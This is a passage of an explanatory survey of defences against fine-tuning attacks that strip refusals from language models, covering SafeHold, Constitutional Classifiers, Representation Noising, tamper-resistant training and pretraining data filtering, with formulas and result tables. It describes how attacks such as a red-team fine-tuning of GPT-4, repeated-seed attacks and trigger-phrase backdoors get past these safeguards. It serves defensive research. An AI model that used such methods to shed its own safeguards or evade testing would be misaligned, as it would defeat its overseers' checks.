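Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems because the company checks the model's behaviour rather than its training data. The attack on GPT-4 changed the model so much that a few dozen test requests would have revealed it. Smaller changes are harder to judge because ordinary harmless data can also weaken refusals. A strict limit would reject some honest customers' models, while a loose one would let a partly successful attack through. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger phrase would pass any test that left the phrase out.

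The company can also limit who may fine-tune its strongest models. Zhan and colleagues attacked GPT-4 in a red-teaming exercise with OpenAI, which did not then offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to ordinary customers, so an outsider could not simply have repeated the attack. Limiting what customers could adjust did not prevent the attack, which needed little more than the ability to upload examples. Restricting access depends on the company knowing who its customers are, and the fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported suggest that a determined group can get past ordinary checks.

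### Keeping refusals during training

SafeHold, the defence that Tian and colleagues proposed in 2026, does not try to recognise harmful examples. The company trains on whatever the customer submits, but adds a small amount of safety training to every update. It prepares eight harmful requests and one refusal in advance, and records the probabilities that the original model gives to each possible first token of its reply. Training then reduces the sum

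$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + \mu\, L_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here $L_{\text{customer}}$ is the imitation loss on the customer's data. For request $i$ of the $m = 8$ prepared requests, $q_i$ holds the original model's first-token probabilities and $p_i$ holds the current model's. The second term grows as the current model's probabilities move away from the original's. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the imitation loss on the whole refusal. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the two safety terms.

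Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful request-answer pairs on general topics. They tested the models on three sets of requests for malicious code, along with safe requests that sound dangerous and a standard programming test. They also tried five existing defences. The two with the lowest attack success rates were LiSA, which alternates the customer's training with safety training, and Buffer-and-Reinforce, which adds a separately trained refusal module afterwards. The table shows averages over the five models.

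| Version | Harmful code requests answered | Safe requests refused | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.03% | 4.34% | 41.95% |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 95.08% | 58.95% | 38.17% |
| LiSA | 47.37% | 10.76% | 34.76% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.82% | 5.46% | 33.42% |
| SafeHold | 23.05% | 2.73% | 48.41% |

With SafeHold, the models on average ended up answering fewer harmful requests than they had before the attack, but the rates varied widely between models. On one of the three sets, Llama 3.2 3B answered 6.18% of the requests and Mistral 7B answered 44.94%.

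The researchers also trained versions with parts of the defence missing. The average attack success rate was 71.91% when they preserved only the first-token probabilities, 43.34% when they trained only on the refusal, and 61.68% when they preserved the first-token probabilities and trained on just the first token of the refusal. Such a defence therefore has to cover the rest of the refusal too, which fits their earlier observation that a model can open with a refusal and then comply.

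The defended models solved more programming tasks than the originals, so by this measure the defence improved useful performance. That is hard to explain, since the training data consisted of general harmful requests, not programming exercises. Perhaps fine-tuning changed how the models format their code. Another odd result is that models trained to comply, with no defence, refused 59% of safe requests. The paper explains neither result, so both utility measures deserve some caution.

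SafeHold is sensitive to the weight of its refusal term. For a DeepSeek coding model, the average attack success rate was 34.75% at the chosen weight, 69.65% at half that weight and 59.19% at double. The headline result comes from the same benchmarks on which the chosen weight was the best of the three, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

A larger gap is that the paper doesn't show whether an honest customer's model would learn its task as well with SafeHold as without it. A company would need to know that before applying the defence to everyone. The paper defines datasets that mix harmful and harmless examples, but reports results only for entirely harmful ones. The researchers also didn't test data from an attacker who knew about the defence and wrote examples to counteract it.

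SafeMERGE, another of the five defences in the comparison, is meant to repair a model after fine-tuning by merging selected layers with those of the original model. It reduced the average success rate only from 95.08% to 82.75%.

### Filters outside the model

A company that hosts a model can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built such filters from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model generate requests and answers of both kinds, then used these examples to train one classifier to check incoming requests and another to check replies as the guarded model wrote them.

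The harmful half of this data resembles what an attacker collects from an oracle, but the training has a different goal. A classifier of this sort reduces a loss such as

$$L_{\text{filter}} = -\big[h \log s + (1-h)\log(1-s)\big]$$

where $h$ is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, and $s$ is the probability of harm that the classifier assigns. Training on a harmful answer raises $s$ for similar text. The imitation loss would instead raise the probability of writing it.

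In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to get round refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave forbidden answers to 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 24%. The researchers concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results provide little evidence about how well the classifiers would work against fraud or hate speech.

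These were prompting attacks on a model that its users had not fine-tuned, but the filter should also help after fine-tuning, because the classifiers have their own parameters, which training the guarded model doesn't change. In the earlier example, a service whose filter let through 5% of harmful requests answered 0.5% of them overall. If fine-tuning raised the model's compliance from 10% to 95%, the service would answer 4.75%. The filter would still block 95% of harmful requests, but the model would no longer refuse most of the rest, so the number of harmful answers would rise almost tenfold.

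The calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on the fine-tuned model's replies. But an attacker who controls the training data also influences how those replies read, so they may differ from the text the classifier learned to recognise, a case the 4.4% result doesn't cover.

None of this protects a model that people can download, because they can run it without the filter. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls stop applying once the weights are open.

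### Safeguards built into open weights

Two methods from 2024 tried to make the weights themselves resist fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, reasoned that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact underneath, which is why an attacker can bring them back so cheaply. They therefore tried to remove the information in the model's activations that it uses to write harmful text. Their training reduces

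$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text and preserves the model's general abilities. The second measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The third is the imitation loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign makes training reduce the probability of those answers. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The noise term spreads the change through all the model's layers. Without it, most of the change occurs in the last layers, and an attack undoes it quickly. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during this training, the defence failed completely.

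The test of the defence used a Llama 2 chat model and attacks that fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. A classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harm. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the defended model's reached only 0.08 to 0.13. Training the model instead on refusals to 10,000 other harmful questions gave no protection, and it scored 0.74 to 0.76 after the attacks. The defended model lost about a point on MMLU and could still learn harmless tasks.

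Rosati and colleagues reported that stronger training could still break their defence, and so could an attack with a different collection of harmful questions. The change of questions matters particularly for the oracle attack, because the attacker chooses both the requests and the model that answers them. A developer has to build the defence before release, without knowing what the attacker's fine-tuning data will look like.

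Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained against simulated attacks instead. At each step, their program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how much protection is left, and then adjusts the parameters from before the attack so that more of it will survive next time. In symbols, the training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + \mu\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

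where $a(\theta)$ is the model's parameters after attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over the simulated attacks. $L_{\text{safety}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities.

The choice of $L_{\text{safety}}$ affected how much of an attack the defence could withstand. When the model was trained to maximise the attacker's loss, it learned to raise that loss only for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding high entropy, so that the attacked model stays uncertain about each next word of the dangerous text, eventually worked over the whole simulated attack.

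The main version of the defence restricts weapons-related knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%, and averaged the results of up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Defended, before attack | Defended, after attack | Score on other subjects, undefended → defended |
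|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Attacks raised the biosecurity score of a model treated with an earlier knowledge-removal method from 31.2% to 64.9%. The new defence kept average scores close to the level of guessing, but lowered scores on other subjects by about 11 points.

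The researchers also built a version that protects refusals, which is closer to what the oracle attack removes, but it worked much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended model's average attack success rate was 63.9%, only slightly below the ordinary chat model's 72.5%. (The 63.9% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) The defended model's score in a test of conversation also fell noticeably, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

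### Repeating the attacks

In their 2024 critique, Qi and colleagues tested the released versions of both defended models. They used the original code and attacks, but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The code for Representation Noising contained no randomness, so the published figures came from a single version of each attack. For the two stronger kinds of attack, the worst of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model.

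Tamper-resistant training did no better. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two attacks left the biosecurity score close to random guessing and that a third raised it to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 30% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. An average over many attacks, such as the 35.2% in the table above, can therefore be accurate and still understate the risk.

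The format of the questions also affected the results. An early version of the model with tamper-resistant training scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format, the model scored above 45%, so it still had some of the knowledge. A revised version no longer had this weakness but gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

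The revised version had also lost far more general ability than the original evaluation suggested. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on programming tasks, compared with 54.7%. Although the defence was aimed at knowledge, it had also weakened the model's refusals. On the harmful instructions that Qi's group had used in earlier work, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

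Qi and colleagues say that a defence that fails against a determined attacker might still stop ordinary fine-tuning from eroding safety by accident, or make an attack require more resources. They ask researchers to state exactly which attacks a defence withstands, much as one rating for safes certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools would need more than 15 minutes to break in. The version of the tamper-resistance paper they examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later version claims hundreds.

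Larger comparisons support the critique. *TamperBench* counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model still reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one of the nine attacks. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different built-in defences, including tamper-resistant training, using weights supplied by the developers of those defences. The paper also cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defence tested by outsiders lasted several hundred.

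Newer tests measure more than the final result of an attack. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, which would show whether a defence fails at once or gradually. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning is too narrow a test for open weights, because someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. A model could therefore resist training on an oracle's answers and still be easy to misuse.

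### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

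Filtering limits what a model can say but doesn't make it less willing to comply. An attacker who fine-tuned a filtered model on an oracle's answers would probably remove its refusals as easily as an unfiltered model's. The model would then try to answer questions about biological weapons, but its answers would be poor. In the scoring formula of Souly and colleagues, the attack raises the factor for willingness and filtering lowers the factor for capability. A score based only on whether the model refuses would not reflect the benefit of filtering.

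The small datasets used in the oracle attack contain little knowledge, so a filtered target would still lack dangerous facts after fine-tuning. To add them, an attacker would need far more data, from an oracle that already had the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even without fine-tuning, their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Filtering also helps only against misuse that depends on specialised knowledge. A developer can hardly remove the skills a model needs to write a fraudulent email, because it needs the same skills to write honest ones.

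Overcoming the filter also costs less than 10,000 steps may suggest. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that this much fine-tuning cost about $200, roughly as much as the whole attack on GPT-4. Larger models cost more per step, but the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps grows with model size. The estimate covers only computing time, so an attacker would still have to find suitable text. For dangerous biology, finding the text may be the harder part, though an expert oracle would make it easier.

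### Defences compared

The measured effects come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Attacker's access | Measured effect | Failed or untested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of uploaded data | Uploads examples to a service | OpenAI's service blocked some harmful prompts, but the examples of Zhan and colleagues still passed | Detection rate unknown; harmless answers from a compromised teacher |
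| Safety test of the finished model | Uploads examples to a service | No direct measurement; a test should reveal a change as large as the one in GPT-4 | Small changes; behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Restricted access | Has to qualify as a customer | No direct measurement | Fraudulent accounts |
| SafeHold | Uploads examples; the company controls training | Attack success of 23.05%, compared with 95.08% undefended | Mixed or harmless customer data; data written to defeat it |
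| Constitutional Classifiers | Uses a hosted model | Success of prompting attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Models that an attacker has fine-tuned; other kinds of harm |
| Representation Noising | Has the weights | Harm score of 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 undefended | Failed in repeated runs and with different harmful questions |
| Tamper-resistant training | Has the weights | Average biosecurity score of 35.2% after attacks, compared with 70.5% undefended | Scores passed 60% in repeated runs; weak protection of refusals |
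| Filtering of pretraining data | Has the weights | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological threats | Information in the prompt; much larger models; misuse that needs no special knowledge |
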